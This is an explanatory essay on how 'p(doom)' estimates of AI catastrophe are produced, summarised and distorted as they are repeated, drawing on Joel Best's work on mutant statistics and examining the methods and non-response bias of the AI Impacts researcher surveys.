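# Probability-of-doom figures and mutant statistics in the public debate on AI risk

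## Two kinds of doom figure and how to read them

P(doom) is shorthand for the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. AI researchers, and lately journalists and politicians, use the term when they compare estimates of how dangerous the technology might be. Each p(doom) is one person's own estimate, and the event, the deadline and the conditions vary with the speaker.

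Even casual followers of the debate over AI risk have probably seen two figures. One is the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a ten percent chance of AI driving humanity extinct. The other is the "10 to 20 percent" given by Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies much of today's AI.

The claim about half of researchers summarises the answers to a 2022 survey of people who publish machine-learning research. AI Impacts, a think tank in Berkeley, California, ran the survey. According to its report *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), nearly half of those who answered gave the worst outcome listed a probability of ten percent or more. Hinton's figure is one man's degree of belief. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes him as telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really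 just making a wild guess".

Neither number is a frequency. An insurer can estimate how many drivers in a thousand will crash next year from records of past drivers, but there are no records of past AI catastrophes. The sentence about researchers is confusing because its two percentages measure different things. The half is a count of researchers, while the ten percent is what those researchers believe. Surveying more researchers, or surveying them better, would make the count more precise, but the belief would still be only as good as the researchers' judgement.

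### Probability as a degree of belief

Statisticians and philosophers call a number of this kind a subjective probability. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to a guess about a match between two teams that have never played each other. A spectator with no results to count can still think that team A has a 20 percent chance of winning, which means she should regard odds of 4 to 1 as fair. If she bets $1 on team A at those odds, she expects to win $4 a fifth of the time and lose $1 the rest of the time, so she breaks even on average (0.2 × $4 = 0.8 × $1). She should take the bet at longer odds and refuse it at shorter ones.

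Spectators make guesses like this every week, so over a few seasons somebody could check whether the teams they rated at 20 percent won about a fifth of their matches. Nobody can do this for p(doom), because human extinction would happen at most once and nobody would be left to check the forecast. Axios states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Numbers are still useful, mostly because words hide disagreements. The same explainer points out that "I'm optimistic" can mean a risk below 1 percent to one person and below 20 percent to another, and they may not notice until they give figures. But a person's estimate can change from one day to the next with no new information, depending on what happens to be on their mind, so the gap between one person's 10 percent and another's 15 probably means very little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025)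 gives a more meaningful gap, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99 percent and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks like Hinton, at effectively zero.

People outside the field often hear a p(doom) as a frequency. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison is fair about the stakes, since a ten percent chance of catastrophe is a lot for either kind of probability, but the evidence differs. An aircraft maker's figure would rest on tests and on parts with known failure rates, whereas inside an AI lab, the article explains, ten percent can express enormous uncertainty about a technology with no precedent.

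### From forum shorthand to headlines

The term p(doom) started on internet forums. An early use, possibly the first, is a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the long-run dangers of technology. The programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suggested that some of them wanted attention. He was not writing about AI in particular. His examples were Al Gore and the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. By April 2010 the forum had a post, *Disambiguating Doom*, about how loosely people used the word "doom".

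For years p(doom) was used mostly by LessWrong's readers and AI researchers. It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists, including Hinton, began to warn the public about AI. By July general news outlets were explaining the term to their readers. In March 2024 Sean Thomas published a ranking of estimates in the British magazine The Spectator, from LeCun at the bottom to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky at more than 99 percent. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* calls p(doom) a "pseudo-scientific manner" of expressing the strength of a belief. Isaac King, a member of the LessWrong community, argued in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that the term actively harms the discussion because nobody can tell what it refers to.

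Doom figures reached their largest audience so far in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives, in a post that drew over 110 million views by Axios' count. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent. Millions of people learned that week that AI researchers routinely give such estimates, and most had no reason to know what the numbers meant.

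### Three summaries of the same ten answers

Unlike a personal estimate, a survey figure combines many people's answers. There are several ways to combine them, and they give very different results when the answers vary as widely as they do on this subject.

Suppose ten researchers each estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and their answers are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 90 percent.

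| Summary | Working | The sentence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Median | The answer in the middle of the line; with ten answers, halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5 | "The typical researcher puts the risk of extinction at 5 percent." |
| Mean | The total divided by the number of people: 143 ÷ 10 = 14.3 | "On average, researchers put the risk of extinction at 14 percent." |
| Share at or above ten percent | Four people (10, 10, 20 and 90) out of ten | "Forty percent of researchers see at least a one-in-ten chance of extinction." |

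All of these sentences are true and describe the same ten people on the same day. Someone who read them in three different newspapers would probably think that there had been three surveys, or that opinion had changed sharply. The 5 percent figure sounds almost reassuring, while the 40 percent figure makes the profession sound alarmed.

The mean is the most sensitive to extreme answers. Here one person's answer of 90 makes up well over half of the total. If that person had said 20, the mean would fall from 14.3 to 7.3, while the median and the share would not change. The mean of 14.3 is also higher than eight of the ten answers. "The average researcher thinks" is therefore a poor way to report it, though the mean should not be discarded, since the person who answered 90 is a respondent like any other.

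The share has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how far above the line people are. It would be 40 percent whether the four most worried researchers had all answered 10 or all answered 90, but the mean would be 5.3 in the first case and 37.3 in the second. The share also depends heavily on where somebody draws the line, because answers cluster on round numbers. Changing "10 percent or more" to "more than 10 percent" in the example lowers the share from 40 percent to 20, since two people gave exactly 10. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on AI Impacts' 2023 survey, uses both phrases.

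The invented answers are similar to the real ones. For the 2022 question about extremely bad outcomes, AI Impacts reported a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14 percent, with nearly half of respondents answering 10 percent or more.

Two misreadings come up when these figures are quoted outside the survey. One is to confuse the probability researchers give with the share of researchers who give it. AI Impacts has warned readers that "median 5 percent" does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe. The reverse mistake would be to read the 40 percent in the example as a 40 percent chance of extinction. Nor does the figure mean that four in ten researchers expect extinction, since only one of the ten thinks it more likely than not.

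The other misreading comes from the word "average". IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave the 2023 result as "an average estimate of 5%". The 5 percent was the median, and the mean answer to that question was about 14 percent. Statisticians do count the median as a kind of average, so the phrase is defensible, but most readers will take it to mean the mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article hostile to the survey, described the median correctly and more clearly by saying that half of respondents gave a probability of 5 percent or more. That wording differs only in its number from the much stronger claim that half of them gave 10 percent or more.

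### What a complete figure contains

A reader can make sense of a doom figure, or compare it with another, only with answers to five questions.

- Who answered? It may be one person or several thousand, and the kind of people matters too: *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Thomas' table has the mean answer of 44 AI safety researchers, 30 percent, as one row among the estimates of single people, as though the 44 were another pundit.

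- What event? Axios notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. These can come apart. *Disambiguating Doom* points out that billions could die and humanity still recover, and that a permanent dystopia could destroy most of what is valuable about the future with nobody going extinct. Hinton's own figure is a case in point. In the interview that Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes, 10 to 20 percent is the chance that AI systems "take over", but Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, give it as the chance of human extinction within three decades. There is a subtler ambiguity in the word itself, which *Taboo P(doom)* raises: "the probability that we're doomed" can mean the chance that a bad outcome will happen or the chance that it is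 already inevitable. Someone who thinks disaster likely but preventable would give a high number for one and a low number for the other.

- By when? *Stop talking about p(doom)* separates the chance that AI kills everyone in 5 to 10 years from the chance that it does so in 80 to 200, and one person could hold wildly different values for the two. Deadlines are also easy to garble. Hubinger wrote of the next decade, which from September 2026 runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* has "this decade", which leaves about four years, and credits the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" in the plural. The likeliest explanation is that it fused his probability with Coxon's remark about the end of the decade. The body of the article has Hubinger's version right.

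- On what condition? Many estimates assume that somebody builds a certain kind of AI first, and leaving that out can double a number or halve it. Take a person who sees a 50 percent chance that anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) this century, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. Her conditional figure is 20 percent. Her overall figure is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent, plus whatever risk she sees from weaker systems. She could honestly give either as her p(doom).

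- How did the answers become one number? For a survey this means the median, the mean or a share above some threshold, with the threshold stated. For a personal estimate there is nothing to combine, though a range such as 10 to 20 percent raises a small question of its own: whether the speaker is unsure between the two ends or is simply rounding.

The familiar claim about half of AI researchers leaves out several details. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, nearly half of the machine-learning researchers who answered gave a probability of ten percent or more that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". High-level machine intelligence here means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents answered on the assumption that such machines will exist at some point. The question set no deadline beyond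 "in the long run".

Hinton's figure is harder to interpret. In the Fortune quotation, the person and the event are clear, but there is no deadline. He had just raised the possibility that AI systems get much smarter than people and then take control. It is unclear from the quotation whether his 10 to 20 percent assumes that they do get much smarter or already allows for the chance that they don't.

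## Why statistics change as they are repeated

Probability-of-doom figures lose deadlines and definitions on the way from surveys to headlines, as American figures on crime, drugs and illness did for much of the twentieth century. The people who traced those earlier figures explained well how this happens. The best known of them is Joel Best, a sociologist at the University of Delaware who wrote *Damned Lies and Statistics* (2001). He wrote about ordinary social problems, long before newspapers argued over AI risk, so he could not have shaped his account to suit one side of this debate.

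### Why everybody wants a number

Sociologists use the term claims-making for efforts to persuade others that some condition is a problem and that somebody should act on it. Campaigners, scientists, civil servants, companies and politicians all do it. The term is neutral, and covers a doctor's warning of a real epidemic as well as a crank's warning of an imaginary one.

Public worry about a problem can rise or fall independently of the problem itself. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (1994), in *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s*, point out that in 1979, when drug use in the United States was at a peak, drug abuse was not among the problems people named most often in Gallup polls. In September 1989, after use had fallen for most of a decade, 64 percent of respondents to a New York Times/CBS News poll called it the country's most important problem. Some of that worry had a real basis, since crack cocaine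 was almost unknown before 1985. But claims-makers also had to win the public's attention, and only a few issues can rank near the top of the public's concerns at once.

A number helps a social problem compete for attention. Debates about social problems raise questions that seem to demand numbers, such as how many people are affected, whether the problem is getting worse, and what it will cost. As Best noted in 1990, big numbers work better than small ones. But when a problem is new, usually nobody has been counting cases. Criminologists call the unrecorded cases the dark figure. An activist who is sure that the problem is serious and knows that many cases go unrecorded will probably guess high, and can do so in good faith.

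Reporters want facts, and an activist's figure looks like one. *Beware of Statistics* (Dini, 2003) quotes a passage in which Best explains that reporters often cannot find any other figure, so they use the activist's, and their story becomes a source for other reporters, officials and experts. *"Mutant Statistics," "Stats Wars," and Other Abuses of Descriptive Statistics* (Case, 2001), a review of Best's book, repeats a blunter explanation that Best took from the cartoonist Scott Adams, which is that reporters are paid the same whether they research a story painstakingly or write down whatever people say.

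In *(Continued) Vitality of Mythical Numbers*, an article on American drug statistics, Reuter (1984) found that government agencies routinely produced implausible figures because people expected the government to know much more than it did. Agencies often don't know the true figure, but admitting this is awkward when they are responsible for dealing with the problem.

### How a sound number goes bad

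Some statistics are bad from the start because they rest on guesses or dubious data. Others are sound until somebody mangles them. In *Telling the Truth About Damned Lies and Statistics*, Best (2001) calls these mutant statistics and discusses four kinds of mangling, which are generalisation, compound error, transformation and confusion.

Generalisation means stretching a figure to people or cases it never covered. The common claim that 10 percent of the population is gay goes back, Case explains, to Alfred Kinsey's 1948 report, which said that 10 percent of males had gone through a period of three years or longer, at some point from age 16 to age 55, when they were almost entirely homosexual. Kinsey meant the males in his sample, and he had sought out gay men and former prisoners to interview. People who repeated the figure dropped the three years and applied it to all men and women. The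 surveys Best had in 2001 suggested that no more than 3 percent of American adults were practising homosexuals.

Using a wrong number in a further calculation produces a compound error. Kinsey's 10 percent was used in a widely reported estimate that a third of all teenage suicides, or about 1,500 deaths a year, involved gay or lesbian adolescents. Best found that the estimate relied on the inflated 10 percent, another doubtful fraction and an arithmetic mistake. With more credible assumptions he got about 6 percent, or some 270 deaths out of the same total. His figure also depends on assumptions, but readers can see and dispute them.

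Transformation changes what a number counts. Activists estimated that 150,000 American women had anorexia. At some point people began repeating the figure as the number of women who died of it each year, and this version spread to influential books, newspaper columns and talk shows. Death certificates attribute about 70 deaths a year to anorexia, so the new version was about 2,000 times too high. Certificates may well miss some cases, such as when a doctor records only heart failure. But undercounting can't explain the gap, because anorexia mainly affects young women, and only about 55,500 American women and girls aged 15 to 44 died each year from all causes.

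People garble statistics out of confusion when the statistics are too complicated for them. In Best's most famous example, a graduate student opened a dissertation proposal with the sentence "Every year since 1950, the number of American children gunned down has doubled." Best assumed that the student had copied it wrongly, but when he looked up the 1995 journal article the student cited, he found exactly the same sentence.

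If guns killed one child in 1950, the smallest possible starting point, and the number doubled every year, there would be two deaths in 1951, four in 1952, and 2ⁿ deaths after n years. Best continued this calculation to the year of the article.

| Year | Deaths in that year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 2¹⁵ = 32,768 | The FBI identified 9,960 criminal homicides, with victims of all ages |
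| 1980 | 2³⁰ ≈ 1.1 billion | More than four times the US population |
| 1983 | 2³³ ≈ 8.6 billion | Nearly twice the world's population |
| 1987 | 2³⁷ ≈ 137 billion | More than the 110 billion people estimated ever to have lived |
| 1995 | 2⁴⁵ ≈ 35 trillion | The year the article appeared |

The article's author told Best that the figure came from the Children's Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Its 1994 yearbook contains the sentence "The number of American children killed each year by guns has doubled since 1950." The article used "every year" to describe the doubling instead of the deaths, which turned a factor of 2 over 44 years into a factor of 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion. The author, the journal's editor and the student all missed the error.

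Even the original sentence was less alarming than it sounded, which readers may overlook when they dismiss the 35 trillion figure. The US population grew by about 73 percent over the same years, so a doubling of deaths was a rise of only about 16 percent per person (2 ÷ 1.73 ≈ 1.16). Some of the Fund's statistics on violence also counted everybody under 25 as a child, and figures for gunshot deaths often include suicides and accidents.

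People who warn against bad statistics garble them too. Dini's column in a metal-finishing trade journal explains the difference between relative and individual risk with a study of yearly stool tests for colon cancer. It says that 3.4 percent of the unscreened group died of the disease and 2.6 percent of the screened group, and that screening therefore cut deaths by 33 percent. But a drop from 3.4 to 2.6 percent is a cut of about 24 percent, so at least one figure went wrong between the study and the column.

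### Numbers that nobody counted

Thirty years before Best, Max Singer of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, debunked a figure that was wrong from the start. His article *The Vitality of Mythical Numbers* (1971) examined the claim that heroin addicts in New York City stole two to five billion dollars' worth of property a year. The research organisation RAND and the US Attorney General both used such estimates.

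The usual calculation assumed that 100,000 addicts each spent an average of $30 a day on heroin, or about $1.1 billion a year in total (100,000 × 365 × $30). Because a fence pays a thief at most a quarter of the value of stolen goods, the addicts had to steal $4 to $5 billion worth. Singer still arrived at about $1 billion after allowing for the time addicts spent in prison, the cash they stole, and what they earned by dealing and prostitution.

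Singer then estimated how much addicts could be stealing. Shops in the city sold about $15 billion of goods a year, and he assumed that shoplifters took 1 percent of that, or $150 million. He assumed that burglars hit one in five of the city's 2.5 million households each year and took $200 each time, for a total of $100 million. He also assumed that muggers took $100 from one New Yorker in ten, which added $80 million. The total was $330 million, even if addicts committed all of these thefts. Singer thought that $250 million was a better estimate, and perhaps still too high. He said that anyone could establish this much with "five minutes of thought".

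His method doesn't need good data. He chose inputs that were very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten, and an error of a factor of two would hardly matter because the claim was about ten times too big. The text that The Arizona Skeptic reprinted in 1992 puts the muggings at $8 million, but 800,000 robberies at $100 each come to $80 million, so at least one copy of the article contains an error.

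Singer added a case from the 1950s, in which a US Senate committee on organised crime announced that Americans gambled away $20 billion a year. One of its staff admitted that they had no real idea. A California commission had said $12 billion and a man in Chicago had said $30 billion, so the committee chose a number in between.

An older figure arose in much the same way. Spillane's *The Forgotten Drug War* traces the claim that the United States had one million drug addicts to a Treasury committee that reported in June 1919. The committee had asked doctors and pharmacists how many addicts they were treating. Only 30 percent of the doctors replied, reporting 73,000 addicts. Assuming that the other 70 percent were treating addicts at the same rate, the committee arrived at 238,000. It then allowed for addicts not seeing a doctor and put the total at one million, apparently as a compromise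 between two other agencies' estimates of 750,000 and 1.5 million. The historian David Courtwright later put the maximum at about 300,000.

The figure of one million addicts circulated well before the report. Congressman Henry Rainey, who headed the committee and was sponsoring tougher drug laws, had been promoting it to newspapers, and it appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association in March 1918. By December a business journalist was writing of 1,000,000 "known" addicts, though the doctors had reported 73,000.

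When Reuter returned to Singer's subject in 1984, official estimates still had addicts committing more property crimes of certain kinds than actually took place. In his view, there was "strong interest in keeping the number high and none in keeping it correct". He also argued that hardly any policy depended on the number, since everyone already agreed that the drug problem was big, so nobody had much reason to check it. A rise in the estimate could still bring calls for more money, which gave the agencies a further reason not to correct it.

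### When the figures are right and the picture is wrong

An editor can also change how people interpret a number without changing the number itself. *Shocking Numbers and Graphic Accounts* (Orcutt and Turner, 1993) examines how the American press used an annual survey of drug use among high-school seniors in 1986. Drug stories rose from less than 1 percent of the space and time in the national media in the first three months of that year to nearly 5 percent from July to September. Editors wanted figures to go with these stories, and the survey had results for every year from 1975 to 1985.

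Most of the changes from one year to the next were small. For a major article in Newsweek, a graphic artist cut off the bottom of the graph and narrowed the range of the vertical axis. If 12 percent of students used a drug one year and 13 percent the next, for example, a graph starting at zero would show the second point about 8 percent higher than the first, while a graph starting at 11 percent would show it twice as high. Goode and Ben-Yehuda quote Orcutt and Turner as saying that the artist turned statistically nonsignificant fluctuations into "striking peaks and valleys".

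Other articles reported the share of people who had tried a drug by age 27 in a way that implied they had done so during high school. The percentage was correct, but it covered a much longer period. The Los Angeles Times made a similar mistake when it reported Hubinger's estimate for the next decade as an estimate for "this decade".

Orcutt and Turner attribute the distortion to competition between news organisations, which would explain why it came in a burst. When one magazine has a dramatic graph, its rivals want one too. In New York Times/CBS polls, the share of people who named drugs as the country's biggest problem rose from 2 percent in April 1986 to 13 percent in August. The coverage probably contributed to this rise, though two well-known athletes had also died of cocaine overdoses that June. Coverage fell sharply in the last three months of the year.

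### What tends to happen to a repeated number

Together, these cases suggest that people who repeat a number drop its qualifications, change it in ways that make it more striking, and keep using it after somebody has corrected it.

Qualifications are easily lost because a sentence reads better without them. The economist Julian Simon described a case in an article that The Arizona Skeptic printed alongside Singer's. In 1979 the environmentalist Norman Myers wrote that some scientists had "hazarded a guess" that the extinction rate "could now have reached" 100 species a year. Later projections were about 40,000 a year and, by Simon's account, treated an upper limit as a best estimate. The World Wildlife Fund then wrote in a fundraising letter that some scientists expected the loss of "up to" a million species by 2000, but later in the letter it dropped "up to" and discussed "the loss of 1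 million species".

Much of the drift towards more dramatic claims can be explained without bad faith, because most qualifications weaken a claim and people who drop them to save space make it stronger. But the direction of the change depends on who is repeating the number. Best stresses that bad statistics come from wealthy corporations and government agencies as well as from advocates for the poor, and a company that wants to reassure the public has reason to prefer a small number. Best, Singer and the others also chose to write about numbers that had gone wrong, so their cases don't show how often people repeat a number accurately or make it less dramatic.

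Corrections fail because, once a number has been copied into books and articles, a correction reaches only some of their readers. The article claiming that child deaths doubled every year is still in hundreds of libraries. Kinsey noted that his 10 percent did not describe all men, but fifty years later people were still applying it to everyone, and it had come to matter to them. Case writes that gay and lesbian activists often challenged lower estimates, which made their community look smaller. The claim about half of AI researchers could last in the same way because it is short, striking and useful to people who sincerely believe that the danger is real.

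### A mutated number can still be close

A number with a poor source can still be roughly right. The figure of 100,000 addicts in New York, discussed in Singer's article, was a popular guess with little evidence behind it. Singer checked it against the number of addicts locked up. He put the number in prison or compulsory treatment at 14,000 to 17,000, and observers thought a typical addict spent a quarter to a third of his time locked up. Multiplying by three or four gives a total of 42,000 to 68,000, which Singer considered compatible with his estimate of 70,000. By that estimate, the guess was less than 50% too high, although the theft figure that people derived from it was about ten times too high.

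Tufte (2006), who used Singer's article in his teaching for years at Princeton and Yale, argues that a critic has to show that a particular number is exaggerated, not just say that policy numbers usually are. Some policy numbers are far too low. When Reuter studied heroin use again in 2021, he and his colleagues found that an official survey understated the number of frequent users by at least three-quarters.

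Best could check the gun claim against FBI records, and Singer could check the theft claim against figures for the city's shops, but nobody has a comparable record for p(doom). Readers can still find mutations by comparing a quoted figure with what the respondents or the speaker actually said, though this doesn't test whether the original estimate was any good. A misquoted figure could even be closer to the truth by accident.

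The same checks apply to people who want a number to be smaller. After the Million Man March in Washington in 1995, the Park Police estimated the crowd at about 400,000, and the Nation of Islam's leader, Louis Farrakhan, blamed racism for the low figure. A team at Boston University used the same photographs to estimate 870,000, which it later revised to 837,000, give or take 25 percent. Almost all of the difference came from how tightly each side thought people were standing. The police allowed 3.6 square feet per person, while the higher figures implied about half that, roughly the space each person has in a packed lift. Best thought the higher figures were gross exaggerations, but he seems to have thought that even 400,000 was slightly too high, because crowds listening to speakers tend to spread out further than the police had assumed.

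Simon was right that the figure of a million species rested on guesswork, but his own figure needs the same scrutiny. He wrote that a fair reading of the data suggested a loss perhaps one-thousandth as large. As he acknowledged, his data covered only extinctions of known animals. They left out every species that disappeared before anyone had described it, which made the problem look smaller.

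## How the AI Impacts surveys arrive at their figures

To check whether the claim about half of AI researchers has mutated, a reader has to go back to its source, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace led all four editions. In October 2025 she answered the survey's critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which also explains how the survey works. She mostly describes the 2023 edition but says the others were very similar.

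### Who gets an invitation

AI Impacts searches for the email addresses of researchers who published at a few leading venues and writes individually to everyone it can find. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two of the top machine-learning conferences. Most research in this field appears at conferences, not in journals. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research, which raised the number of invitations from about 4,000 to about 20,000.

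Outsiders can check a rule like this. If the organisers chose the experts themselves, their idea of an expert could shape the result, and a link that people could forward would mostly reach friends of those who care about the subject. But the rule also determines who counts as an AI researcher. A doctoral student who was fifth author of a paper on image compression gets an invitation, while an engineer who has built AI systems at a company for ten years without publishing does not.

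The invitation is deliberately vague. In 2023 it described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, though it linked to earlier editions of the survey. AI Impacts announces the survey in advance, offers respondents $50, and sends many reminders. The reminders seem to raise the response rate a lot. In 2022, when Grace tested different logos and affiliations on small batches of researchers, 8 to 9 percent of them answered, compared with about 17 percent after several reminders. The payment is mainly meant to attract people who find the topic dull, since those who find it fascinating would probably answer without it.

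### Who sees which question

To cover many topics in about 15 minutes, AI Impacts shows most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents. Some critics have misread the resulting small number of answers to a question as a sign that most people skipped it. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96 percent of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it, and 90 percent answered the most skipped question, which asked when machines would replace AI researchers.

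Random allocation makes the result slightly less precise but does not bias it. If half of 1,321 people picked at random from 2,778 respondents say "ten percent or more", the share among all 2,778 would very probably be within about two percentage points of a half. Self-selection can bias the result, because people who choose to answer may differ in opinion from those who don't, and a bigger sample doesn't fix that.

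The doom figures come from two kinds of question. The survey has included the extremely-bad-outcome question, about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence, since 2016. Its instruction, reproduced by the prediction-market site Mantic (2024), is to say "how probable you find the following kinds of impact, with probabilities adding to 100%". The five options run from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as the example of "extremely bad".

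*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first edition, gives the median answers as 20 percent for extremely good, 25 for on balance good, 20 for neutral, 10 for on balance bad and 5 for extremely bad. Each person's answers had to add up to 100, but these medians add up to only 80. Means would add up to 100, but medians need not. For example, if three people each put all 100 points on a different outcome, the median for every outcome is zero.

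In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that the levels of badness in this question had come to seem ambiguous, so she added two questions with more explicit wording. Both ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general wording gives the cause as any future advances in AI, while the control wording gives it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 AI Impacts added a third version, the general wording with a deadline of 100 years.

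Every respondent gets the extremely-bad-outcome question and, at the end of the survey, one of three extinction-or-disempowerment questions. In 2023, 97 percent of respondents answered the first question and 95 percent answered one of the other three. About half got the general wording, and about a quarter got each of the other two. Half of the respondents had already answered a question about more everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction.

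Grace argues that the three versions can be read together. Anyone who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance within 100 years must give it at least a 5 percent chance of ever happening, so if all three groups have a median of at least 5 percent, researchers as a whole put the overall risk at 5 percent or more. The logic is valid, but respondents did not always follow it, since the narrower control wording got a higher median than the general one.

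### What the four editions found

The 2024 edition is the hardest to trace. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The risk figures in the table come from two news reports, one by the Hungarian financial site Portfolio and the other, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, by the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The reports agree on the median, the mean (to the nearest percent) and the number of respondents.

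| Edition | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median | Mean | Share at or above ten percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | Extremely bad outcome: 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | About 4,271 | 738 | 17% | Extremely bad outcome: 5%; general: 5%; control: 10% | Extremely bad outcome: 14% | Extremely bad outcome: 48% |
| 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | 15% | Extremely bad outcome: 5%; general: 5%; control: 10%; within 100 years: 5% | General: 16.2% | 38% to 51%, depending on the question |
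| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% | General: 10% | General: 18.3%; three wordings pooled: 18.2% | Three wordings pooled: 51% |

The median answer to the extremely-bad-outcome question in 2022 was 5 percent, but answers varied widely. Of the respondents, 48 percent gave ten percent or more, 25 percent gave exactly zero, and about 27 percent gave something in between. A newspaper could have reported, just as accurately, that a quarter of researchers saw no risk of an extremely bad outcome.

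On the general wording, the median doubled from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, but this does not mean that researchers became twice as worried in fourteen months. The mean, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives as 16.2 percent for 2023, rose by only about an eighth. The median jumped because answers cluster on round numbers, and few people choose anything between 5 and 10. It stays at 5 while slightly fewer than half of respondents say 10 percent or more, and moves to 10 once that share passes half, even if only two or three people in a hundred have changed their minds.

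The pooled share probably rose from 2023 to 2024, even though 51 percent appears in both years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 51 percent for 2023 as the top of a range across several questions, whereas the 2024 figure pools the answers to three wordings. The pooled share for 2023 must have been below 51 percent unless all three wordings tied at the top, but the size of any rise can't be calculated from these figures.

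The 51 percent figure is also weak evidence of a majority, so a fair summary is "about half" rather than "most." It comes from 1,489 answers, and even if the respondents were a perfectly random sample of researchers, chance alone could move it about two and a half points either way.

The pool of respondents also changed. The survey expanded from two venues to six between 2022 and 2023, though the medians did not change. The response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts then set aside the answers of people it had invited by mistake. By subtraction, there were 472 of them, or 23 percent of all replies. Removing them is sensible, but that is a large share. In the FAQ, Grace had criticized a rival survey of AI researchers for apparently excluding 20 percent of its completed responses.

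On its website, AI Impacts calls the 2024 edition, which had 1,580 respondents, "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time". The description fits the 2023 edition, which the same page lists with 2,778 respondents, so somebody probably carried it over. The error is small, but it is the kind that Best described, and it appears on AI Impacts' own site.

The timing of the 2024 survey's results is likely to cause more confusion. They came out in the same month as Coxon's resignation post and Hubinger's estimate, so readers could easily mistake them for the profession's view of the events of 2026, although the respondents had answered 21 months earlier.

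### Who bothers to reply

In 2023 about 85 percent of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not answer. If they are less worried than those who did, the published figures are too high. This is the most serious objection to the survey, and it concerns non-response bias more than the response rate itself. The relation between the two is simple:

true share = (response rate × share among those who answered) + (non-response rate × share among those who did not)

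In 2022 the response rate was 17 percent, and 48 percent of those who answered the question about an extremely bad outcome gave it a probability of ten percent or more. If the same share of nonrespondents would have done so, the figure for everyone surveyed is also 48 percent. If only 30 percent of them would have, it is 0.17 × 48 + 0.83 × 30, or about 33 percent, and "half of researchers" should have been "a third". The response rate indicates how large the error could be, but not which figure is right.

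Grace defends the response rate by citing Hamilton (2003), an analysis that found a median rate of 26 percent across 199 surveys but suggested about 10 percent for those sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, similar in size and recruitment, got 4 percent. By these standards, 15 percent is respectable and the 10 percent of 2024 is ordinary. But every survey in the comparison has the same problem, so a typical rate is not very reassuring.

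Grace's better arguments are about how bias could enter the results. People who want to raise the figures, or who resent the subject, can only act on those feelings if they know what the survey is about, and the invitation doesn't tell them. They could find out by opening the survey, but only around 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and those who left could see no more than three pages, of which only the third mentioned extinction. They might also guess the subject if they recognised the organisers. The logos of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI, and of AI Impacts made no visible difference to response rates in 2022, though Grace admits this was not a careful experiment.

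Some respondents might also have quit the survey in annoyance when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95 percent of those who answered anything finished it. Grace works out the worst case, in which the 5 percent who left were the least worried people and the 5 percent who skipped the last risk question were the least worried of those who remained. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, where the answer is still 5 percent.

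AI safety researchers probably reply more often than others. Grace has heard that they look out for the survey, and a handful have written to check that their colleagues had received invitations. To put an upper limit on the effect, she uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal", which is meant for people with a particular interest in the subject. Even if all of them had given ten percent or more, removing them would lower a 50 percent share of such answers only to about 44 percent ((50 − 10.3) ÷ (100 − 10.3)).

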